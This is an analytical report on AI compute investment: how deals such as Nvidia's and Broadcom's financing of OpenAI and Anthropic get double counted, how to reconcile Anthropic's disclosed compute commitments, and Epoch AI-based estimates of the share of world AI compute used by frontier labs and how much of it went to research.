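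Companies also take a bigger risk on buildings than on chips. Microsoft has tried to match its spending on processors and other short-lived assets to the length of its customers' contracts, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. A building lasts through several such contracts, and a site that opens with research chips may serve customers for most of its life.

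## What deal announcements count twice

Company accounts and cost estimates cover equipment purchases. News about AI investment is more often about deals, such as a stake in a lab, a cloud contract or an order for chips, and several deals can involve the same money.

Suppose an investor puts $10 billion into an AI lab. The lab commits all of it to a cloud provider, the provider buys $8 billion of chips, and the chipmaker reports $8 billion of revenue. Adding the four announcements gives $36 billion, but the new equipment is worth $8 billion. The other $2 billion of the investment covers the provider's other costs and profit.

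Only the cloud provider's purchase of chips is capex. The investment helps fund that purchase, the cloud contract is a promise to pay for using the chips, and the chipmaker's revenue is the same purchase from the seller's side. Totals of hyperscaler capex avoid this double counting as long as nobody adds the deals to them.

Critics call it circular financing when a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. In the example, if the investor is the chipmaker, it gets back $8 billion of its $10 billion as revenue. The new equipment is worth $8 billion whoever the investor is, but a sale funded by the chipmaker is weaker evidence of demand, since the lab might not have bought the chips with anyone else's money.

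### OpenAI's deals with Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft

Nvidia's best-known deal with OpenAI started as a $100 billion letter of intent, a statement of plans that usually doesn't bind either side. By early 2026 it had become a $30 billion equity stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). A total of announced deals that still includes the original figure is $70 billion too high.

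Nvidia has also agreed to support a data center project in Ohio that could give OpenAI about 8 GW of capacity. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes*, reported that Nvidia had cut its planned backstop from $250 billion to less than $120 billion. The final figure was up to $105 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026).

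This is a guarantee, so Nvidia should have to pay only if the project's backers don't get the money they are owed. *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) reports that the guarantee covers a first phase of 4.25 GW and that Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in the energy company SB Energy. The first 0.8 GW should open by 2028. The deal's headline value is $105 billion, but the planned investment is $1.5 billion and no chips are working yet.

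AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, made a different kind of deal with OpenAI in October 2025. OpenAI agreed to install 6 GW of AMD chips, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026. In return, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages that depend on the installations and on AMD's share price. The shares work like a discount on the chips, and the discount grows if AMD's share price rises. The companies set the deal's size in gigawatts, so any dollar value for the whole deal depends on an assumed price.

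There is evidence of what OpenAI has actually paid Microsoft. The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and paid about half of that, roughly $17 billion, to Microsoft, which also owns part of the company. In October 2025, OpenAI had also promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, which would take nearly 15 years at the 2025 rate of spending.

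OpenAI's revenue that year was $13.1 billion, or 38% of its costs. Investors had to cover most of the rest, although some costs, such as pay in shares, may not have required cash. Little of OpenAI's revenue came from its investors. Microsoft bought $303 million of its products and SoftBank $867 million, together about 9% of revenue.

### Anthropic's investors, suppliers and customers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, rent computing capacity to it and use its models (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The table compares their investments with the minimum amounts Anthropic has promised to spend with them. The minimums come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

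| Company | Investment in Anthropic | Anthropic's minimum spending | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $13 billion by April 2026; up to $20 billion more, tied to milestones | $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Google | $30 billion that Google can tie to revenue targets, besides earlier investments | $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion, announced in November 2025 | $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

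Amazon's $13 billion is the sum of $8 billion in notes (loans that convert into shares) from 2023 to 2025 and the $5 billion reported in Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). The Google figure comes from Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). Forlini gives lower figures for potential financing, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon, perhaps because both companies have already paid part of their pledges.

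Even if the three companies pay all the conditional amounts, the investments in the table total $68 billion, about a quarter of the $276 billion that Anthropic owes them. Google's earlier investments would raise that share somewhat. Anthropic will have to get most of the money from its customers or from other investors.

The minimums are fairly firm. If Anthropic spends less than it promised with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can cancel parts of the Microsoft contract, but only for capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered or if Microsoft breaks the agreement. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) points out that before the filing, outsiders couldn't tell whether the labs' announced commitments were minimum payments or upper limits.

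Some funding announcements include money that companies had already pledged. Microsoft and Nvidia pledged up to $15 billion to Anthropic in November 2025, and the $30 billion funding round of February 2026 included part of it, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A round in May included $15 billion that cloud companies had already committed, according to the website longform.social. Adding up the announcements could count as much as $30 billion twice.

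Other large figures involve no payment. Amazon recorded a $16.8 billion gain on its Anthropic stake in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). The gain reflects a higher valuation and didn't give Anthropic any money to spend. Such valuations are also uncertain. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) finds that Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differ by $15.7 billion.

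The deal closest to pure circular financing is with Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips and leases some of them to Anthropic. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent, but Anthropic can't draw the money in cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every three months, so $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years. Anthropic's Broadcom leases total $161.2 billion, so the notes could cover about a quarter of that.

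Removing all the double counting is hard using only public documents. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, but both sides named each other in only four. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, but its prospectus does not name Akamai.

### Reconciling the totals for Anthropic

A compute commitment is a contract to buy or lease computing capacity over several future years. When Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale on October 26, 2026, it left the total of its commitments blank, so reporters worked out their own. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, list the main parts:

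- $265.6 billion of purchase commitments at the end of June
- $321.4 billion of leases that Anthropic had signed by then but that hadn't started
- about $245 billion of obligations from new or amended agreements after June
- $125–150 billion of Google's TPU computing from 2028 to 2031, which is an estimate and which Anthropic kept out of its table of commitments

The first three add up to $832 billion. Global Data Center Hub warns that Anthropic's measures overlap, so the correct sum would be lower. The published totals differ mainly in which of these parts they include.

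| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of commitments, plus the TPU estimate |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | At least $475 billion of cloud purchases, plus chip leases |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | All compute commitments |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, November 2 | All purchase and lease commitments |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic, November 10 | The same, updated |

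Forlini dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025. That date is wrong if Global Data Center Hub's figures are correct, because purchase commitments and unstarted leases totaled only about $105 billion then. The contracts in the $417 billion run for one to 20 years, as the purchase commitments do. The figure therefore probably consists of purchase commitments, including some from after June, and excludes most of the leases.

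Adding the $321.4 billion of leases to it gives $738 billion, close to the total in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Leases therefore seem to explain most of the gap between the low and middle totals. The gap would be wider if Forlini had left out the TPU estimate. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a figure of roughly $800 billion, which is about what one would expect from the $832 billion after removing some overlap.

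Anthropic filled in the blank in its first amendment. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports the new total of $895.4 billion, at least $63 billion more than the October figures imply. About $7 billion of the increase comes from higher minimums for Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The rest could be new contracts or conditional ones that the earlier categories left out.

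The latest total, $900.9 billion, is the best figure for everything Anthropic has signed. It leaves out some expected spending, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) estimates at $150–175 billion. That is $25 billion more than the TPU estimate alone, so it probably includes another deal. Adding this spending would bring the total to about $1.05–1.08 trillion.

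AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is in agreements that someone can still terminate or that depend on conditions, such as a partner finding the money to build. Excluding those agreements leaves about $682 billion in firm commitments. A reader could reasonably put Anthropic's commitments anywhere from $682 billion to more than $1 trillion, depending on how certain the spending has to be.

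### Why commitments can't be added to yearly capex

The simplest reason is that they cover different lengths of time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the schedule:

| Period | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion due | $70.7 billion |
| October 2026 to December 2030 (includes the row above) | $451.6 billion | $106 billion |
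| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

Only 8% of the $900.9 billion total is due in the first 12 months. That 8% is about a tenth of the combined capex that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta plan for 2026, while the full total exceeds that capex.

Even the $70.7 billion shouldn't be added to capex, because much of it is rent for equipment that another company has already counted. Anthropic's own capex was only $482 million in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of capacity costs $38 billion to build and $8.5 billion a year to own and run. A lab that rented it at cost for five years would commit $42.5 billion. Adding that rent to the capex would give $80.5 billion for a site that cost $38 billion to build.

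The same contract can also appear in a cloud company's backlog, the value of the services that customers have ordered but not yet received. Amazon's cloud division had a backlog of about $578 billion at the end of September. Anthropic's minimum equals 19% of that, by Sean's calculation. Adding the labs' commitments to the cloud companies' backlogs and capex can therefore count one data center three times.

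Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts OpenAI's commitments at $750 billion, which would bring the combined total with Anthropic's to about $1.65 trillion. That total roughly indicates how much computing the two labs want over the next two decades, but it is a poor measure of how much they already have.

Commitments can also grow much faster than compute. Anthropic's purchases and unstarted leases rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, from $105 billion to $587 billion. No lab can install hardware that fast, and many of the leases don't begin until 2027 or 2028. A burst of contracts reflects when a company made its plans, and the capacity arrives over the next several years.

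### Do circular deals inflate demand?

Critics argue that a supplier can create its own sales by paying its customers to buy, and that other investors then take the revenue as evidence of demand and put in more money. Tech Times considers circular financing the real legacy of Nvidia's deal with OpenAI. An interviewer in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes the financing deals between hyperscalers and labs as a recurring worry.

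Chips bought with vendor finance, in which a seller helps a customer pay, are as useful for research as chips bought with cash. For example, a company set up for the purpose borrowed about $35 billion, bought TPUs and leased them to Anthropic, with Broadcom guaranteeing $29 billion of the debt. The money pays for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute*. If they are about as efficient as Nvidia's GB200, a gigawatt of them provides 1.2 million H100e, or 6% of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025.

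If the defenders are right, circular financing is no reason to reduce an estimate of the chips that exist now. If the critics are also right, it is still a reason to expect fewer chips later, because orders that depend on suppliers' money could stop when the suppliers can't or won't keep providing it.

The labs differ in how much their orders depend on that money. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion. On balance it had used only about $10 billion of investors' money, so its customers must have paid for most of its computing. OpenAI's customers covered much less of its costs in 2025, so the critics' case is stronger for OpenAI.

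Prices are also evidence against fake demand. Anthropic reports that compute under short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than under its multi-year deals. If labs were ordering capacity that nobody needed, compute should be cheap to rent at short notice. But high prices don't prove that demand will last, since labs spending investors' money can also bid them up.

When chipmakers are already selling everything they can produce, an investment from one of them in an AI lab mostly helps that lab get chips that someone else would have bought. This would leave world compute about the same but give frontier developers a larger part of it, so circular deals would increase the share of spending that goes to frontier research. When chips are plentiful, the same investment is more likely to increase total compute.

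The supplier also doesn't get all its money back. Bernstein estimates that GPUs make up about 39% of the cost of a data center. If OpenAI spent all of Nvidia's $30 billion on new data centers with Nvidia GPUs, Nvidia would get back about $12 billion in GPU sales, and somewhat more if it also sold the networking. The rest would go to builders, power companies and other suppliers. At Foxconn's figure of $47 billion per gigawatt, $30 billion pays for about 0.6 GW, compared with 2.1 GW for the original $100 billion.

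That difference of 1.5 GW is the best argument for discounting conditional pledges. Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI shrank by 70%, and its backstop for the Ohio project by 58%. But Anthropic's commitment to Microsoft grew from $30 billion in November 2025 to at least $44.9 billion now. There are too few cases to calculate a reliable discount, so it seems safer to count conditional money only when somebody pays it.

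Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its commitments around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. Its commitments have increased more than eightfold since then. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom and the lenders would look for another tenant for the TPUs. The world would have as much compute as before, but the new tenant might use it to serve customers or choose which ads to show rather than to train frontier models.

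## What chip counts show about who uses AI compute

Contracts show what labs have agreed to pay for, often years ahead. Measuring how much compute they already use requires counting chips and tracing them to their users. Epoch AI has made the most detailed attempt, and its estimates imply that the five frontier developers used about a third to a half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

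### From chip sales to users

Chipmakers rarely publish how many chips they sell, so researchers have to estimate most of the count from revenue. Nvidia reports its revenue from data center computing and tells investors roughly which chip models are selling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales divides that revenue among the models and uses estimated prices to convert it into chip counts.

The next step converts chips into H100e. For example, Google had ordered 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips by August 2024 for about $15 billion, or $37,500 each, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip owners. A GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e, so the order came to about 1 million H100e.

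Epoch AI then subtracts chips that have been sold but aren't running yet. The deployment lag is the time between a chip's sale and its first use in a data center. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers the hardware, often to a company that assembles servers. The servers still have to be shipped to the data center and installed.

The last step is to work out who uses the chips. For Google DeepMind and Meta's lab, Epoch AI estimates how many chips the parent company has running and what share of them the lab gets. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it starts from the electrical power of the data centers they rent, and for SpaceXAI, it starts from individual sites. "Use" means having the chips available, so idle chips count.

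Many of the inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) gives each one a plausible range, draws many random combinations and reports the median result, with an interval that contains 90% of the results. The intervals can't allow for every mistake. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million because Amazon had disclosed its volumes, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for chip sales. In April it found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, an error of about 1 million H100e, or 5% of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for chip owners.

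### OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

Of the five, only OpenAI has published its total capacity over several years. It had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that OpenAI's power figures cover only the computing equipment. If they also include cooling and other overheads, the equipment accounts for only part of the stated power. The median estimate, which allows for this possibility, for rounding and for a slight upward correction, is 1,950 megawatts of equipment.

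How much compute a megawatt provides depends on the chips. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling about a quarter earlier. On that assumption, by the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.48 H100-generation chips for every chip of the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200. With its share of the server and networking, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts and a GB200 about 2,090. Together, 1.48 H100s and one GB200 draw about 4,240 watts and provide 4.01 H100e, or about 945 H100e per megawatt.

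That calculation leaves out OpenAI's older and less efficient A100 chips. They probably explain why the full model implies a lower average of about 890:

1,950 megawatts × 890 H100e per megawatt ≈ 1.74 million H100e

The 90% interval runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

OpenAI's cloud bills provide a check. They rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, and if spending grew at a steady rate, it was running at about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. Epoch AI divides its estimate of that rate by the going price of an hour on a chip and gets 1.64 million H100e, with an interval of 1.14–2.41 million. The two methods agree well, even though one relies on OpenAI's own statement and the other on press reports and market prices.

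The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate is 384,000 H100e from the power figures and 506,000 from the bills. OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold in 2025 by the first method but 3.2-fold by the second, so its growth rate is less certain than its size.

### Estimates for the five developers

Epoch AI published these estimates in September 2026. They describe the end of 2025.

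| Developer | Median, H100e | 90% interval, H100e | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | An estimated share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | An estimated share of Meta's chips |
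| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Individual data centers |
| Sum of medians | 6,127,000 | | |

Anthropic's figure is based on the OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. About half of that power probably ran Trainium2 chips, which provide 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 977 for Anthropic's other chips. The average is 865 H100e per megawatt, which gives a total of 1.19 million H100e.

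OpenAI wrote the memo for its investors and may have had reason to play down a competitor. But there is physical evidence that Anthropic had a lot of compute. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held the equivalent of about 470,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and a site in Mississippi that probably also serves Anthropic held the equivalent of about 200,000. Anthropic also rented many Nvidia and Google chips.

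SpaceXAI's interval is the narrowest because nearly all of its chips, about 554,000 H100e, were at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, two sites near Memphis that SpaceX has described in public filings. Epoch AI's documentation includes another run of the same model, which puts SpaceXAI's total at 635,000 H100e instead of 615,000, a difference too small to matter here.

The total is more certain than most of the estimates for individual labs, since an overestimate for one lab may offset an underestimate for another. If the errors in the five estimates were independent, the 90% interval for the total would be roughly 5.2–7.5 million H100e. They aren't fully independent, so the interval is probably a little wider.

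### The developers' share of the world's compute

The 6.1 million H100e are 31% of the world total if every chip sold by the end of 2025 was already running, and 51% if chips started running two quarters after they were sold.

A single quarter makes so much difference because sales were growing fast. The quarterly figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* add up to about 4.5 million H100e for the last quarter of 2025, more than a fifth of everything sold up to then.

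But the simple division exaggerates the effect. Epoch AI has already reduced the figures for Google DeepMind and Meta to allow for a lag of about one quarter. If the lag was two quarters, those labs also had fewer working chips than those figures show. The last column of the table applies the same lag to both labs and to the world.

| Assumed lag | World compute in use | Simple share | Share with a consistent lag |
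|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 million H100e | 31% | 36% |
| One quarter | 16 million H100e | 38% | 38% |
| Two quarters | 12 million H100e | 51% | 47% |

A two-quarter lag would also mean that OpenAI had fewer Blackwell chips, which would pull the 47% down a little further.

There isn't much direct evidence on the lag. CoreWeave reported in 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it had chips running within weeks of a site being ready. Other owners may be slower, and overheating racks delayed many GB200 installations by months in early 2025. A lag of one quarter seems the best single assumption, which makes the five developers' share about 38%.

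Other errors are smaller. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* doesn't subtract retired chips, so its world total is slightly too high. But the count also omits, as Epoch AI notes, the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which are relatively few.

Converting this share of compute into a share of spending requires adjusting for differences in chip prices. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $12–13 billion on TPU chips in 2025. Its TPU stock grew by about 2.8 million H100e that year, which works out to around $4,500 per H100e. At the price of Google's 2024 order, a GB200 costs nearly $15,000 per H100e.

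Frontier developers and others both use the cheaper chips, so the price difference distorts the result only slightly. TPUs and Trainium2 made up about 23% of the compute sold worldwide and perhaps 30% of what the five developers used. If these chips cost a third as much per H100e as the rest, the developers' 38% of compute corresponds to about 36% of the spending on chips. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about the lag.

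### How Google divides its chips

Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). About 3.4 million were probably running. It is hard to determine how many of those Google DeepMind used.

Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, has said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025, though it isn't clear whether she was measuring chips, power or dollars. The split also doesn't show DeepMind's share. The cloud half includes compute that Google rents to outside customers such as Anthropic and compute that runs Gemini for businesses that use it through the cloud. The internal half includes DeepMind's research and the consumer version of Gemini, along with advertising, search and Google's other products.

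Epoch AI assigns DeepMind about 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

Applied to the 3.4 million H100e that were running, this gives nearly 1.6 million.

The 35% comes from comparing Google with its rivals. Epoch AI thinks Google sold less AI to businesses than either Anthropic or OpenAI did. Anthropic was probably serving all its customers with less than 1 million H100e, so Gemini's business use should have needed less than that. The cloud half of Google's compute was up to 2 million H100e.

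The 57% is harder to support. Alphabet spent nearly $17 billion in 2025 on a cost category that is mostly shared AI research, which suggests that DeepMind's needs were similar to OpenAI's. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of all Google's compute. That is hard to reconcile with Ashkenazi's statement, because if half the compute went to the cloud and 40% to training, only 10% was left for consumer Gemini, search, advertising and everything else inside Google.

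Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind uses between 32% and 67% of Google's AI compute. DeepMind's share would exceed half only if it used a larger percentage of the cloud half than other Google products used of the internal half. The central estimates for those percentages are 35% and 43%, which would put DeepMind's overall share below half.

### How Meta divides its chips

Meta has no comparable cloud business, so it mainly divides its AI compute between Meta Superintelligence Labs and the systems that rank posts and ads. Some of these ranking systems use the same basic design as chatbots. The ranking systems bring in money directly by keeping users on Facebook and Instagram longer and choosing ads they are more likely to click.

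Meta owned about 2.3 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, of which about 1.7 million were running. Epoch AI attributes 52% of the running total, or roughly 900,000, to Meta's lab and adds about 90,000 that Meta may have rented from cloud companies. Meta had signed rental deals worth perhaps $7–8 billion a year, but most of that capacity hadn't arrived yet.

In early 2025, Meta told investors that most of that year's capex would support its core business rather than generative AI. The lab could still have received more than half of the AI chips, because some of the core business's share may not have been for AI. Suppose 70% of capex was for AI, and the core business received 51% of the total, including the 30% that wasn't for AI. Only 21% of capex would then be for the core business's AI systems. That is 30% of the AI spending, so generative AI could have received the other 70%. Meta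 also made the statement before it started its hiring campaign for the new lab and began to give frontier AI a higher priority.

Outside estimates fall near the middle. Some industry analysts suggested on a podcast in mid-2025 that ranking systems used 50–60% of Meta's chips, and SemiAnalysis attributes to the lab about half of the chips Meta added that year. Epoch AI gives a range of 33–80%, which it describes as rough.

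The guesses about Google and Meta affect the five developers' share about as much as the lag does. The five would have about 5.2 million H100e, or 32% of a world total of 16 million, if both labs were at the bottom of their intervals, and 7.7 million, or 48%, if both were at the top.

### What the rest of the world's compute does

With a one-quarter lag, about 10 million H100e were running outside the five developers. Of these, Meta's ranking systems used roughly 800,000, and Chinese companies owned about 1 million. Google had about 1.8 million that DeepMind didn't use, but this includes some that Anthropic rented, which are already counted in Anthropic's total.

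That leaves at least 6 million H100e without a clear user. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the hyperscalers mainly rent their chips to customers, supply their own AI labs, and run AI features in their products, but Epoch AI doesn't know which use is the largest. Smaller cloud companies probably own most of the Nvidia chips not owned by the hyperscalers, CoreWeave, SpaceX or Chinese customers. Governments outside the US have backed many of these companies' purchases, and Nvidia attributes 15% of its 2025 data center revenue to such national projects.

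The owners also include Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e for training its driving systems, and organizations such as the US national laboratories, which use large clusters for scientific computing, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

Epoch AI suggests that the chips' users included smaller developers of language models and companies that serve models anyone can download. Other likely uses are image, video and audio generation, biology and robotics. Some of this work may advance AI, for instance when a smaller lab publishes a better training method, but it is not research by frontier developers.

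Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, using up to 440,000 H100e according to Epoch AI's high estimate. Including those chips would raise the five developers' share by nearly three percentage points, but none of the added chips would be used for research.

### A longer list of frontier developers

Adding the leading Chinese labs to the list raises the share only modestly. Chinese companies owned roughly 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times article quoted in the newsletter post *Weekly*. If the labs used all of it, the share would rise from 38% to about 45%. They certainly used less, because Chinese internet companies also need compute to rank feeds and serve cloud customers. If the labs used half, the share would rise by less than four percentage points.

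That figure probably leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia chips totaling between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e entered mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls. That estimate doesn't include chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Customs records give a somewhat higher Chinese share than ownership data. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, compared with 72% in the US.

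Amazon and Microsoft also develop large models, but no good estimate exists of how much compute their labs use. Epoch AI presumes they use much less than Google's and Meta's labs, which appear more advanced. If each had a quarter as much compute as Meta's lab, the two would add about 500,000 H100e, or three percentage points.

Counting these two labs and half of the compute that Chinese companies owned would raise the share to about 45%. Broadening the definition of the frontier in this way raises the share less than changing the lag from one quarter to two would under the simple division.

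### Chips that one lab rents to another

Until 2026, one could assume SpaceXAI used the chips its parent company owned. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 (about 280,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Google agreed to rent another 110,000 chips (probably about 280,000 H100e) for $920 million a month from October. A smaller developer, Reflection AI, signed a deal for $150 million a month.

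Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX's two sites held about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026. Anthropic's rental left SpaceXAI with about 1.1 million, and Google's would reduce that to about 800,000 unless SpaceX added more chips in the meantime. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 alone to reach about 1.8 million by early 2027.

Counting chips by owner gives a different result from counting them by user. Adding SpaceX's 1.4 million H100e to everything Anthropic uses would count Colossus 1 twice, because SpaceX owns it and Anthropic rents it, so Epoch AI subtracts the chips an owner rents out. SpaceX's deal with Anthropic therefore moves chips between two frontier developers without changing the total. Its deal with Reflection AI lowers the total for the five developers, because Reflection AI isn't one of them. Its deal with Google would leave the total unchanged if the chips go to DeepMind, but lower it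 if they go to cloud customers.

Rent has become a large part of SpaceX's AI business. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports $7.6 billion of AI revenue in the third quarter of 2026, from computing leases, Grok models and the coding company Cursor. At the agreed rate, Anthropic's rent accounts for about half of that. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts rent from Anthropic and Google at more than half of all SpaceX's income. That seems too high, because Google's contract only began in October and SpaceX also earns money from rockets and satellite internet.

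Udinmwen also reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has sidelined internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine, and has warned that renting out compute might be more profitable than developing new AI. If SpaceX acts on that view, its data center spending will be a poor guide to its own research, much as Oracle's is.

### Evidence since September 2026

Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which runs to December 3, 2026, contains no newer estimate of who uses AI compute, so the end of 2025 is still the latest date with figures for all five developers. The world's stock of chips has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI finds that the compute sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Chipmakers sold 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, so at that pace they would have sold around 40 million in total by the end of September 2026, twice the total nine months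 earlier.

The labs have been expanding too. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with a cloud bill of $6.8 billion for all of 2025. The labs' share of the world total is rising only if they are growing faster than everyone else.

Spending is a less reliable guide to compute than it was a year earlier, because some labs now pay far more for it. If Google's 110,000 rented chips are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, Google pays about $11.50 per chip per hour. In August 2025, the price on a three-year contract was $3.30–3.96. An estimate based only on Google's rent and the 2025 prices would be nearly 900,000 H100e, about three times the likely number.

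## What lab finances show about research and serving users

Frontier developers used roughly 38% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The labs' finances are a better guide to how much of that went to research than chip counts, which don't separate research from serving users. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, and reporters and analysts have tried to divide each company's bill between the two uses.

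Epoch AI took its 2025 figures for Anthropic from press reports. For two smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, it used the financial documents both had to publish when they went public in January 2026. The table adds figures for OpenAI and estimates for Anthropic in 2026 based on its reported totals and a reported profit margin.

| Lab and period | Compute spending | Research | Serving | Research share |
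|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | up to $6.5 billion | at least $2.4 billion | up to 73% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | up to $7.3 billion | at least $2.5 billion | up to 74% |
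| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $180 million | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $192 million | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $12 billion of their $23 billion, or 53%, on research in 2025. The Chinese figures are the best documented, but they are too small to affect any total.

### OpenAI

The 2024 split comes from documents that investors received that September, so it relies on a forecast for the last quarter. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's costs were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. But OpenAI was spreading the research cost over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which would make the actual research spending in 2024 $2 billion. Adding the $3 billion for training gives the $5 billion in the table.

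Research and training made up a similar share of OpenAI's spending whether the $1 billion for research was the whole cost or one year's portion of a cost spread over three years. If it was the whole cost, research and training made up 69% of $5.8 billion in spending. If it was one year's portion, OpenAI spent $3 billion on research, and the share was 77% of $7.8 billion.

For 2025, the $16.3 billion cloud bill is better established than Denain and Wu's even split, because it is close to the roughly $17 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft.

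OpenAI's revenue offers a rough check on the split. In 2024 OpenAI spent 49 cents on inference for each dollar of its $3.7 billion in revenue. At the same rate, its $13.1 billion of revenue in 2025 would have required $6.4 billion of inference, leaving $9.9 billion, or 61%, for research. The research share could still be half if serving became more expensive relative to revenue, for example because the number of free users grew faster than the number of paying ones. A research share of 50–60% seems fair.

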